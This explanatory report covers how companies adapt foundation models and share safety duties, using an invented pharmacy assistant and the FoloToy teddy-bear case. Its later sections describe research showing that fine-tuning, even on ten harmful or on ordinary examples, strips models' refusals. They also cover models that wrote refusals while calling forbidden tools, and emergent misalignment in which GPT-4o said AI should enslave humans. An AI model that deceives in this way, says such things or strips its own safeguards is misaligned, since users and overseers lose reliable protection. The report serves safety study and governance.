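# Building products and APIs on adapted foundation models, and who is responsible for their safety

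## How a trained model becomes part of a product

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on very broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The name comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), whose examples included the language model GPT-3. EU law calls most such models general-purpose AI models. Most companies that sell AI products do not train one. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), so a bank or a retailer usually adapts a model that someone else trained and builds software around it. The company may offer the result as its own product or as a service to other businesses through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

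At the end of training, the developer has a very large file of numbers. A language model is a network of simple computing units, and each number, called a weight or parameter, sets the strength of a connection between them. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network predicts well which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. A second, shorter round of training makes the model follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The weights then stay fixed, so the model uses the same numbers to process every message and keeps nothing from the conversation in them.

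A trained model file is only one part of a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

### Four ways to adapt a model

Companies adapt models with fine-tuning, system prompts, retrieval and tools, often all at once. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. The other methods change what goes into the model or what the surrounding software does with its output.

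Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a customer assistant, one example might be a customer's question paired with a good employee's reply. The training software compares the model's predictions with the real reply, token by token, and shifts the weights slightly to make that reply more likely. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of hardware because the software has to store several extra numbers for each weight during training. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, it takes about ten times as many chips as running the same model.

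The cheaper method trains a small added set of weights, called an adapter. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the best-known version, low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and uses in its place

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Give B 16 columns and A 16 rows (engineers call this number the rank) and the two together hold 131,072, which is 128 times fewer. Only those numbers change in training. B starts at zero, so the first training step begins from exactly the original model, and a company that unloads the adapter has the original back.

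Researchers still disagree somewhat about whether an adapter works as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines found no difference on small and medium-sized datasets, but found that adapters trained less efficiently once the dataset exceeded what they could store. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects less favourable results. In one comparison that used the same training procedure for both methods, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples. For most products, a gap of that size probably matters less than the saving in chips, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for large models. Although the original weights stay frozen, a model running with an adapter computes with W′, and its behaviour can shift in areas that the training examples never touched,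 including its refusals of harmful requests.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the application sends to the model as text, ahead of the user's message, in every conversation. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which documents two models whose weights anyone can download, describes training them to rank conflicting instructions by source, from highest priority to lowest: system, developer, user, the model's own earlier output, and text returned by a tool. Models trained this way tend to follow the ranking but often break it. Most system prompts are mainly about how the product should operate, not about safety. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of prompts from four community collections, found mostly instructions such as tool protocols and formatting rules, with a smaller share on refusals and legal limits.

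How much can a prompt do for safety? Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under different system prompts. They took H, the share of unsafe requests that a model refused, and F, the share of safe requests that it also refused, and computed two quantities from them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

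where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the model separates unsafe from safe requests better. A lower c means only that it refuses more readily. Prompts that stressed refusal brought c down to 0.30, against 0.55 for prompts that stressed direct answers, and the shift went the same way in all 13 models. Differences in d′ were small and inconsistent: 2.46 under the direct-answer prompts, for instance, and 2.25 under prompts to answer only from evidence. A stricter prompt, then, mostly buys more refusals of every kind, wanted and unwanted. (The result rests mainly on the ten open-weight models, since cost limited the three proprietary ones to 28 to 30 requests each.)

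With retrieval, when a user sends a message, the application searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. If the company replaces a document in the morning, answers that afternoon can draw on the new version without any retraining.

Tools let the model's output trigger an action. The application developer lists the available functions in the model's input, giving each one's name, purpose and required details. When a function fits, the model generates structured text that names it and fills in the details. Ordinary software then carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. The model has no direct access to systems such as a database or an ordering system, so the developer decides which calls go through.

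Many companies use models without changing their weights. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed or pilot systems. Fourteen used models unmodified, five fine-tuned them on examples, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Teams said that fine-tuning takes a lot of work and that each new version of the underlying model requires costly retraining. The sample leans towards the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

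### An invented pharmacy assistant

The example used throughout is invented, including its figures. A pharmacy chain downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of past customer chats so that it replies like the chain's staff. The chain adds retrieval over medicine leaflets and a tool that orders refills. The assistant handles one million messages a month, about 23 a minute on average. The chain also sells small pharmacies access to the assistant through an API.

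Few teams choose this set-up, but it is plausible. The few teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews that used open models did so because high volume made hosted models too expensive or because rules kept them from sharing sensitive data, and a pharmacy chain could have both reasons. An adapter would probably be enough. Thinking Machines estimates that training examples supply information roughly in proportion to their number of tokens, so the chats would supply about 50 million bits. By its counts for a Llama model of this size, a rank-32 adapter would have almost 90 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the model.

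### The path of one request

Suppose a customer writes in the chain's app that her blood pressure tablets are running out, asks for a refill, and wants to know whether she can take ibuprofen in the meantime.

1. The app sends her message to the application server, ordinary software that the chain's engineers wrote. The server identifies her account and loads the earlier messages of the conversation, because the model keeps no memory of them.
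2. An input filter, a separate classifier or set of rules, checks the message. It could block an abusive message, or send one that mentions an overdose straight to a pharmacist.
3. The server searches the leaflets and finds passages on her tablets and on ibuprofen. It joins the system prompt, these passages, the description of the refill tool, the conversation so far and the new message into one long input.
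4. The model processes that input and generates output token by token. Here it first generates a call to the refill tool, with the name of the medicine.
5. The server checks the call against her prescription record, places the order, adds the confirmation to the input and runs the model again. With several tools this loop may turn many times.
6. The model generates a written answer, and an output filter checks it, for instance for a dose that appears in none of the retrieved passages.
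7. The app shows her the reply.
8. The server writes the message, the passages, the tool call, the filter results and the reply to a log.

Real products vary the order of these steps and leave some out. But the model's weights are used only to generate the call and the answer. The model's developer built none of the rest and, in this example, has no access to it.

### Who sees and controls what

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* warns that policy discussions tend to focus on the model developer and overlook the companies that adapt, host and build on the model. The paper grew out of a 2024 workshop with the software platform GitHub. All the parties in the example are listed below.

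| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The lab that released the 8-billion-parameter model | Its training data, methods and test results | The original weights before release, the licence, later versions |
| Hosting service | A cloud company whose chips run the model | Traffic on its machines, as far as contract and technology allow | Which models it runs, and for whom |
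| Company that fine-tunes | The chain | The past chats, and the model's behaviour before and after training | The adapted weights |
| Application developer | The chain | The prompt, leaflets, tools, filters and logs | All of these |
| Deployer | The chain in its own shops; each small pharmacy in its own | Its customers, staff and complaints | Where and how staff and customers use the assistant |
| User | The customer | Her own health and circumstances, and the reply | What she types, and whether she follows the advice |

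One organisation can hold several roles in the chain, and the names for these roles are not settled. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model, and the law uses different terms again.

No single row of the table covers the whole process. Reed and colleagues argue that developers know their models' limitations and known failures, but not how others will use them. The companies that adapt models work closest to where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best, but may know nothing of flaws that someone found further up the chain. These gaps come partly from commercial secrecy and partly from a technical convenience that the trade in models depends on. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues,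 2026) points out that a company can fine-tune a model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer need not know who will fine-tune it or why.

Sharing information would help, but some risks arise only when the parts are combined. Suppose the leaflet search cuts a dosage table in two and returns the half for adults, and the fine-tuned model, after training on 50 million tokens of brisk staff replies, rarely asks follow-up questions. A parent asks about a dose for "my son" and gets the adult dose. The engineers who built the search and chose the training chats could each have checked their own part and found it acceptable.

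### Renting a model or holding its weights

With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights on its own machines, and the application sends text through the API and receives text back. Seventeen of the 20 systems that Pan and colleagues studied used closed models of this kind. The supplier can watch for misuse, add filters and cut off a customer. It can also withdraw the model or stop offering fine-tuning. On its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but it may give only about two weeks for preview models. It can shorten any of these periods because of safety or compliance concerns. OpenAI will remove the August 2025 version of GPT-5 from the API on December 11, 2026. In May 2026 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from January 6,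 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. Their existing fine-tuned models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

The pharmacy chain has none of these worries, because its model is a file of about 16 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight, that no supplier can retire or alter. But the chain also gives up the supplier's protection. OpenAI's gpt-oss model card warns that companies using the weights may have to add their own safeguards to match those around OpenAI's hosted models. OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems. Partnership on AI notes that a developer that has published weights cannot in effect shut down what others build with them, and that monitoring may be infeasible where people run the model on their own machines. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter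 model discovers a serious flaw next year, it can publish a corrected version and a warning, but it relies on someone at the chain to read the warning. The small pharmacies reach the assistant through the chain's API, so for them the chain is the supplier that can monitor, change or withdraw it.

### A safety judgement made somewhere else

Before release, the model's developer tested the original model and judged it safe enough, but those tests did not include the chain's system prompt, leaflets, refill tool or customers, or its later changes to the weights. Every later stage has to account for what the tests left out. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), written for companies building on its Llama models, makes the product's developer responsible for assessing the risks of its particular use. Wang and colleagues go further and argue that testing a model apart from its use cannot adequately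 reveal concrete harms, because harm depends on the combination of model and setting.

The model developer's work still matters. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's experiment, how well systems distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones varied far more with the choice of model than with the choice of prompt, so a company that starts with a poor model will not fix it with instructions.

A developer's good test results carry over least to products that give the model tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time simulated tools in six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals, and recorded separately what each model wrote and which tools it called. In one pharmaceutical run, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called the tools that query clinical data and export documents. Such contradictions occurred in all six models,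 219 times even when the system prompt contained explicit safety instructions. A developer that tested only the written answers would have counted all 219 runs as refusals. Changing only the closing lines of the prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. Most of the scenarios were deliberate attempts to trick the model, so these numbers do not predict how often an ordinary customer would meet the problem.

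## Dividing the safety work between model developer and application developer

After the lab tests the original model, safety work remains before customers use the product. If the companies involved don't write down who does what, each can assume that another has done it. A table that names an owner for every safety task can prevent this.

### Choosing an owner for each task

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule for deciding which organisations should take on a safety task. The profile is voluntary guidance from the University of California, Berkeley, and adapts a general framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to foundation models. Under the rule, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to do something useful about the risk, or the opportunity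 to develop that capability. It should also do so if it has substantially more of these than the other companies involved. A reasonable belief that it might have them is enough.

The rule can give one task to two parties. For instance, both the lab and the pharmacy chain can foresee some ways of misusing a medicine chatbot, so both should look for them. A company that could learn to run a test also can't excuse itself by never learning. But the rule doesn't consider who created the risk. Reed and colleagues would allocate responsibility by each party's contribution to the risk, as well as its knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the system would still carry the main responsibility. If a flaw in the lab's training data led to bad answers about a medicine, the chain might be the one to notice, but on this view the lab would bear some responsibility for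 having caused them.

Barrett and colleagues give examples of what each developer should do. Model developers should run the tests that require direct access to the training data or the model, look for foreseeable uses and misuses, and pass what they learn to the companies that build on the model. Application developers should define the specific setting, manage its risks, ask the model developer for any information they lack, and report serious flaws and incidents back. Companies that fine-tune should also consider the guidance for model developers if they change the model substantially, because fine-tuned versions often have capabilities the original lacks. The pharmacy chain both fine-tunes the model and builds the application, so it has to work through both lists.

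The parties in the chain can draw up their table of responsibilities by following the path of one request, writing down what could go wrong at each step, and adding the work that comes before and after launch. For each task, they identify who has the information and who could act on it. They then name a specific team or job title, so that people know whom to contact in an emergency. Where two parties qualify, they pick one to lead and write down what the other must supply. Barrett and colleagues also repeat NIST's advice to keep the people who manage testing separate from those who manage development.

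The result might look like this (the entries, like the chain, are invented).

| Safety task | Owner | Why this owner | What the owner provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model for dangerous capabilities and record its limits | Model developer | Built the model and has the training data | Model card, later warnings |
| Compare refusals before and after fine-tuning | Chain's machine-learning team | Has both versions and the past chats | Test results for each version |
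| Decide which medicine questions the assistant may answer | Chief pharmacist | Knows the medicines, the customers and the professional rules | Written list of permitted and barred topics |
| Keep the leaflets current and sensibly divided into passages | Medicines information team | Receives leaflet changes | Dated record of changes |
| Limit what the refill tool can order | Software engineers | Control the server that carries out the calls | Order limits, and tests of them |
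| Set the filters and the route to a human pharmacist | Software engineers, with the chief pharmacist's approval | Control what enters and leaves the model | Filter settings, counts of blocked messages |
| Test the finished assistant as a whole | A test team that built none of it | Can see all the parts working together | Signed release report |
| Tell customers that they are using an AI, and train shop staff | Shop managers; the owner in each small pharmacy | Deal with customers in person | Notices, training records |
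| Collect complaints and report model flaws to the lab | Chain's safety lead | Receives the logs and complaints | Incident reports |
| Watch for warnings and corrected versions | Chain's machine-learning team | Only the chain can replace its copy of the weights | A decision on each notice |
| Switch the assistant off | Duty pharmacist | Can judge the danger to patients at any hour | A rehearsed procedure |

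Naming the lab in the table does not oblige it to do anything. The chain downloaded a file under a licence and may never have spoken to anyone at the lab. EU law requires some model developers to share information, but that does not guarantee a useful answer. So the chain should decide beforehand whether it will run a test itself or choose another model if the lab's documents lack a result it needs. The row for testing the finished assistant covers faults like the halved dosage table, which no team would find by checking only its own part.

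### What the model developer supplies

Model developers usually communicate with downstream companies through documents. A model card describes a model's abilities, limits and risks. A usage policy sets out what people may use the model for, sometimes with extra conditions for sensitive uses such as medicine. Models with open weights also come with a licence to copy and change them.

In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing model weights, as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, but only 376 had any fields about safety and only 106 came with a usage policy. When the researchers searched the cards for safety-related terms, the most common topics were information security, chemical, biological, radiological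 and nuclear dangers, and bias. The pharmacy chain could not learn from any of these how often a model gets a dose wrong. The more popular models in the sample were no better documented than the less popular ones, but cards from Meta and Google mentioned safety topics more often than those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

Counting keywords is a crude measure, since a card can mention a danger without giving anyone a way to manage it. Chae and colleagues found many cards that warn a model may generate harmful content but do not describe the test, the failures the developer saw or the conditions under which the safeguards weaken. Developers also seldom disclose in the cards whether they trained the model on another model's output, so a downstream company can't tell where the model's refusals came from or what faults it may have inherited.

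The usage policies for open models also have a legal weakness. About 61% of the 500 models came under permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, which software developers wrote for ordinary code and which grant broad rights for any purpose. If a lab publishes a separate policy that forbids certain uses, the licence may override it. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, for example, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user never had proper notice of. Chae and colleagues want a standard safety card, standard usage policies, and licences written for model weights that include those policies. These changes would settle some of the legal doubt but, as they acknowledge, would not make open weights easier to monitor.

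A pharmacy chain that rented a hosted model would face stricter terms. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 treats medical guidance to consumers as a high-risk use, so a qualified professional must review the output before it reaches the customer, and the company must disclose its use of AI. Anthropic also requires customer-facing chatbots to make clear that the user is dealing with an AI. On a plain reading, Anthropic's terms would require a pharmacist to check the assistant's answer about ibuprofen before the customer saw it, while OpenAI's terms leave more room to argue about what involvement is appropriate. Both companies revise these policies, so the chain would need to check the current versions.

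The rules on children differ more. OpenAI bars under-13s from its own chatbot and Anthropic bars under-18s, according to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Those limits do not apply to products other companies build on the same models. OpenAI lets several toymakers use its models and has said that the toymakers are responsible for keeping minors safe. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, yet the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini.

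### The teddy bear that came back

In November 2025 PIRG published tests of several AI toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. When the researchers mentioned "kink", the bear explained the subject in detail and asked about the user's own sexual preferences, according to AFP's report in eNCA, *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. It went further in conversations of up to an hour. The researchers conceded that a child is unlikely to use that word or press the point as an adult would, but the bear kept introducing explicit ideas that nobody had asked about.

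FoloToy let customers choose which company's model powered the bear. Landymore reported in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that the sexual material came from tests with GPT-4o. In tests with a model from the French company Mistral, the bear described where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light the matches. Both companies' models produced harmful output in the same toy, so FoloToy's own safeguards were probably too weak to catch it.

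PIRG published its report on November 13. By the next day, OpenAI had told PIRG that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). Those policies prohibit using OpenAI's services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range. The audit took one week, and the bear was back on sale before the end of November.

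Nobody outside the companies seems to know which model the bear then ran on. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the web page where customers choose the bear's model. AFP found a statement on FoloToy's website that the bear now used a chatbot from ByteDance's Coze platform. In 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. OpenAI has not explained the discrepancy. FoloToy may have advertised falsely, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI has published.

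The bear itself may well have improved. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* describes tighter limits on topics, which the company enforces in its own cloud software and users can't change. It also quotes PIRG's finding on retesting that the bear was "better behaved". If this account is right, most of the repair was in the part of the product that FoloToy had always controlled.

The case is less encouraging as an example of enforcement. OpenAI acted within a day, but only after an outside group had bought the toy, tested it and published the results. The suspension had little effect on FoloToy because it could switch to another supplier; the company says its toys do not depend on any single one. New customers also face few checks. When PIRG signed up as a developer with five companies, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number.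 Only Anthropic asked what the product was for and whether minors would use it. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against violations, and that it runs classifiers to detect harm to minors.

A supplier also needs to know whose account to suspend. In November 2026 the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a reply meant for someone at risk of self-harm (Stan, 2026, *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*). No one could establish who makes the toy. A shop can stop selling such a toy without knowing the maker or the model. In December 2026 Amazon began removing many AI toys from its store and introducing safety checks for the rest (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).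 These measures may do more for children than another account suspension, but they only help with products sold through a large retailer.

### Everyone's part and nobody's product

The table for the pharmacy assumes that safety work divides neatly into parts. Some researchers reject this assumption, including David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"* (2023), which drew on interviews with engineers. Engineers build AI products from modules that other people made, and they tend to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. In the summary given by *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), they then see harm elsewhere as someone else's business. One machine-learning engineer interviewed for *No One to Blame* (2026) said, "I am just using someone else's component." *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes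 a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor records make it hard to trace a failure or find the party that could repair it.

On this account, a responsibility table could make things worse by giving each team a signed document showing that the harm was outside its row. The objection has force, but it concerns how people use the division of labour, and nobody is going to build these products without one. The sensible response is to make someone responsible for the whole product. In the pharmacy's table, the independent test team has this role before launch and the duty pharmacist has it afterwards. Both need the authority to stop the product even when every individual part has passed. More disclosure between companies would not be enough. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that duties that rely on providers' disclosures do not adequately address fragmented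 responsibility, particularly for AI agents, which plan and act with little human oversight.

In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners who build on existing models, surveyed another 86, and compared their concerns with 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents. Most of the developers knew what could go wrong. They monitored their systems, added technical safeguards and consulted experts, but unsystematically, and their work was often inadequate at the start of a project, when they prepared and chose a model. This early gap matters because a system prompt will not make up for a poor model.

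The developers mainly blamed a lack of concrete rules and guidance, along with poor documentation from model makers, which fits what Chae and colleagues found in the cards. The study covered general software and excluded safety-critical fields where the law already requires more rigorous engineering. A pharmacy chain answers to pharmacists and regulators, so it may do better than these developers, though it probably hires its machine-learning team from the same labour market.

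### Who should the law regulate?

If model developers can't see what happens downstream and many application developers are careless at the start, lawmakers have to choose which group to put pressure on. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) compares three options for the EU and the UK. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another organisation's model, including by building software around it that changes what it can do. It excludes companies that use a model unmodified.

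Lawmakers could regulate downstream developers directly. A regulator could then act against a company that removed a model's safeguards without waiting for the lab to act. Well-meaning companies would know what to check, and even a light duty to register would help regulators identify downstream developers. But there are a great many of them. Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from over 1,000 client organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and some would give up while others would ignore the rules. A downstream developer may also be unable to comply. It may weaken a model's refusals by accident, and with only API access, it has limited means of detecting or fixing the problem.

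Alternatively, the law could hold the model's developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. The developer would check who its customers are, restrict risky kinds of fine-tuning and leave a margin in its safety assessments for others' improvements. That margin would need to be large. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Many labs already take some of these precautions, and regulating a few rich companies is easier than regulating thousands of small ones.

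The approach has weaknesses, though. The regulator still could not act against a downstream company that caused harm, and a lab could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules forbid the lab itself to do. Labs that feared penalties might ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. Many of the measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

The remaining option is to pass no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which injured people can sue those who carelessly harmed them. Guidance needs no legislation, lets a government try out requirements before making them compulsory, and may influence what courts consider reasonable care. Tort law can deal with dangers that no one foresaw when the rules were written, and it imposes costs only where harm has occurred. But a small company can easily ignore guidance, and an injured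 customer rarely knows how a model works, so will struggle to prove that its developer was careless. Court-made law also changes slowly, and a contract between the companies may already determine which of them bears the loss.

Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance now to both model developers and downstream developers, and that any government regulating model developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments would then watch for harm from modified models, and impose duties on some downstream developers if enough of it appears. This caution fits the evidence, since they found verifiable cases of concrete harm by downstream developers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest that this is partly because it is so hard to show that a modification caused the harm. That difficulty also weakens their plan, because watching for harm works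 only if investigators can find out which model a product uses and how it was modified. In the case of a teddy bear on public sale, journalists and a consumer group could not even establish which model it used.

The authors sketch a test for the duties that might come later. It would apply only to modified versions of models that the law already regulates. A downstream developer would come under it if it knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or had other reasons to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the lab. It would then have to register and show either that the changes had not raised the risk too far or that it had dealt with the risk. If the law covered only the most powerful models, as the UK government was planning, the pharmacy chain's 8-billion-parameter model would almost certainly fall outside it. The chain would then have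 no duties to the regulator under this scheme, even if it weakened the model's refusals without noticing and the model gave a parent the wrong dose.

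## Checking what fine-tuning did to the model's safety

A company can accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. To check for this, the company has to ask the original and fine-tuned models the same test questions and compare their answers. Everyday use may not reveal the problem, because an assistant that answers questions about blood pressure tablets politely and correctly may now also answer questions that the original model refused.

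### Ten examples, then ordinary data

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. The test had 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share that scored 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

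The researchers also trained on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama's rose from under 1% to 16.1% after Alpaca and 12.1% after Dolly. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than the others. A higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more, generally weakened safety further.

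These numbers describe GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI scheduled for removal in October 2026, but newer models show the same effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, training each version on 1,600 harmless examples. They gave every version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138, the share of requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

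How much fine-tuning weakened refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. Most of the weakening came from Alpaca, Dolly and a set of programming requests, which all pair an instruction with a helpful answer. Alpaca raised compliance with harmful requests in all 21 adapters trained on it for the seven main models, by a median of 22 percentage points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, though the maths problems raised compliance in one model, OLMo-2-13B, by 23 to 35 points. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two of the models complied with.

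| Model | Before fine-tuning | Adapter, maths or medical questions | Adapter, instruction data | Full fine-tuning, instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 0.3–1.4 | 34.0–59.0 | 53.5–84.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 1.4–3.8 | 23.3–33.7 | 40.6–70.8 |

Past chats between pharmacy staff and customers look much more like instruction data than like exam questions, so the chain should expect fine-tuning on them to weaken the model's safety. Even a little training can do this. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed step by step, about two-fifths of the final rise had appeared after an eighth of the training. The amount of computation is therefore a poor measure of the damage, though the EU uses it to decide when a company that fine-tunes a model takes on a model developer's duties.

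The results on medical data conflict. After training on the medical exam questions, Cao and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same model, also trained with an adapter on questions from the same collection, gave harmful answers to between 33% and 38% of requests on three test sets. Differences in training settings, test requests or the form of the training answers could each explain the gap. A company can't tell before fine-tuning which result its own model will resemble.

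Published medical models also vary in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared several with the general models they came from. UltraMedical had become safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe had become less safe. Medical training can also do harm unrelated to refusals. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned Qwen3-8B handled safety-critical contradictions worse than the original. A pharmacy chatbot with this weakness might miss the contradiction when a customer says she takes no other medicines and later mentions a blood thinner.

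### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Almost every example in an ordinary training set shows the model answering rather than refusing, so training makes answering more likely. Researchers have proposed several explanations for what changes inside the model.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training. Cao and colleagues tested a version of this idea with probes, simple classifiers that use the network's internal values as it processes a request. They trained the probes on each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Forgetting what counts as harmful is therefore a poor explanation for why fine-tuned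 models comply, at least for these models.

The difference appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, where the probe scored harmful requests closer to harmless ones than before. In versions with weakened refusals, the gap between the two had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in the other versions. The gap was smaller in versions whose compliance had risen more (a rank correlation of −0.87). This suggests that fine-tuning damages the link between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. However, a probe can show only that information is present in the model, not whether the model uses it.

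To investigate why fine-tuning weakens refusals, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, copied internal activity between a safety-trained model and its fine-tuned version. They found that the last layers control whether the model refuses or complies. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase also halved the success rate of harmful requests, without changing any weights. If the model had lost its knowledge of what is harmful, a few opening words should not have helped so much. Of the proposed mechanisms, a damaged link between recognizing harmful requests and refusing them has the best support.

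Another explanation is that a minority of training examples push the weights in a direction that conflicts with the safety training. Guo and colleagues trained separately on the most conflicting examples, the least conflicting examples and a random selection, and all three sets did comparable damage. So conflicting examples can cause the problem, but removing them won't reliably prevent it.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) collects further explanations of why fine-tuning weakens safety. Safety training may act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, or depend on a small share of the weights. Both ideas are consistent with a fragile link. Two other proposals are that a fine-tuned model reverts towards what it learned in its much larger pre-training, and that the damage depends on how similar the new data are to the original safety examples. The probe results don't distinguish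 between these last two.

### When narrow training spreads

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make a model misbehave on unrelated ones, which a test of refusals may miss completely. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of the model's answers were then misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time. The researchers first reported this effect in February 2025 and call it emergent misalignment.

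They also trained models on secure code, and on the same flawed code with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither produced similar behaviour in the original tests, which led them to suspect that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. The models trained on flawed code still refused most openly harmful requests.

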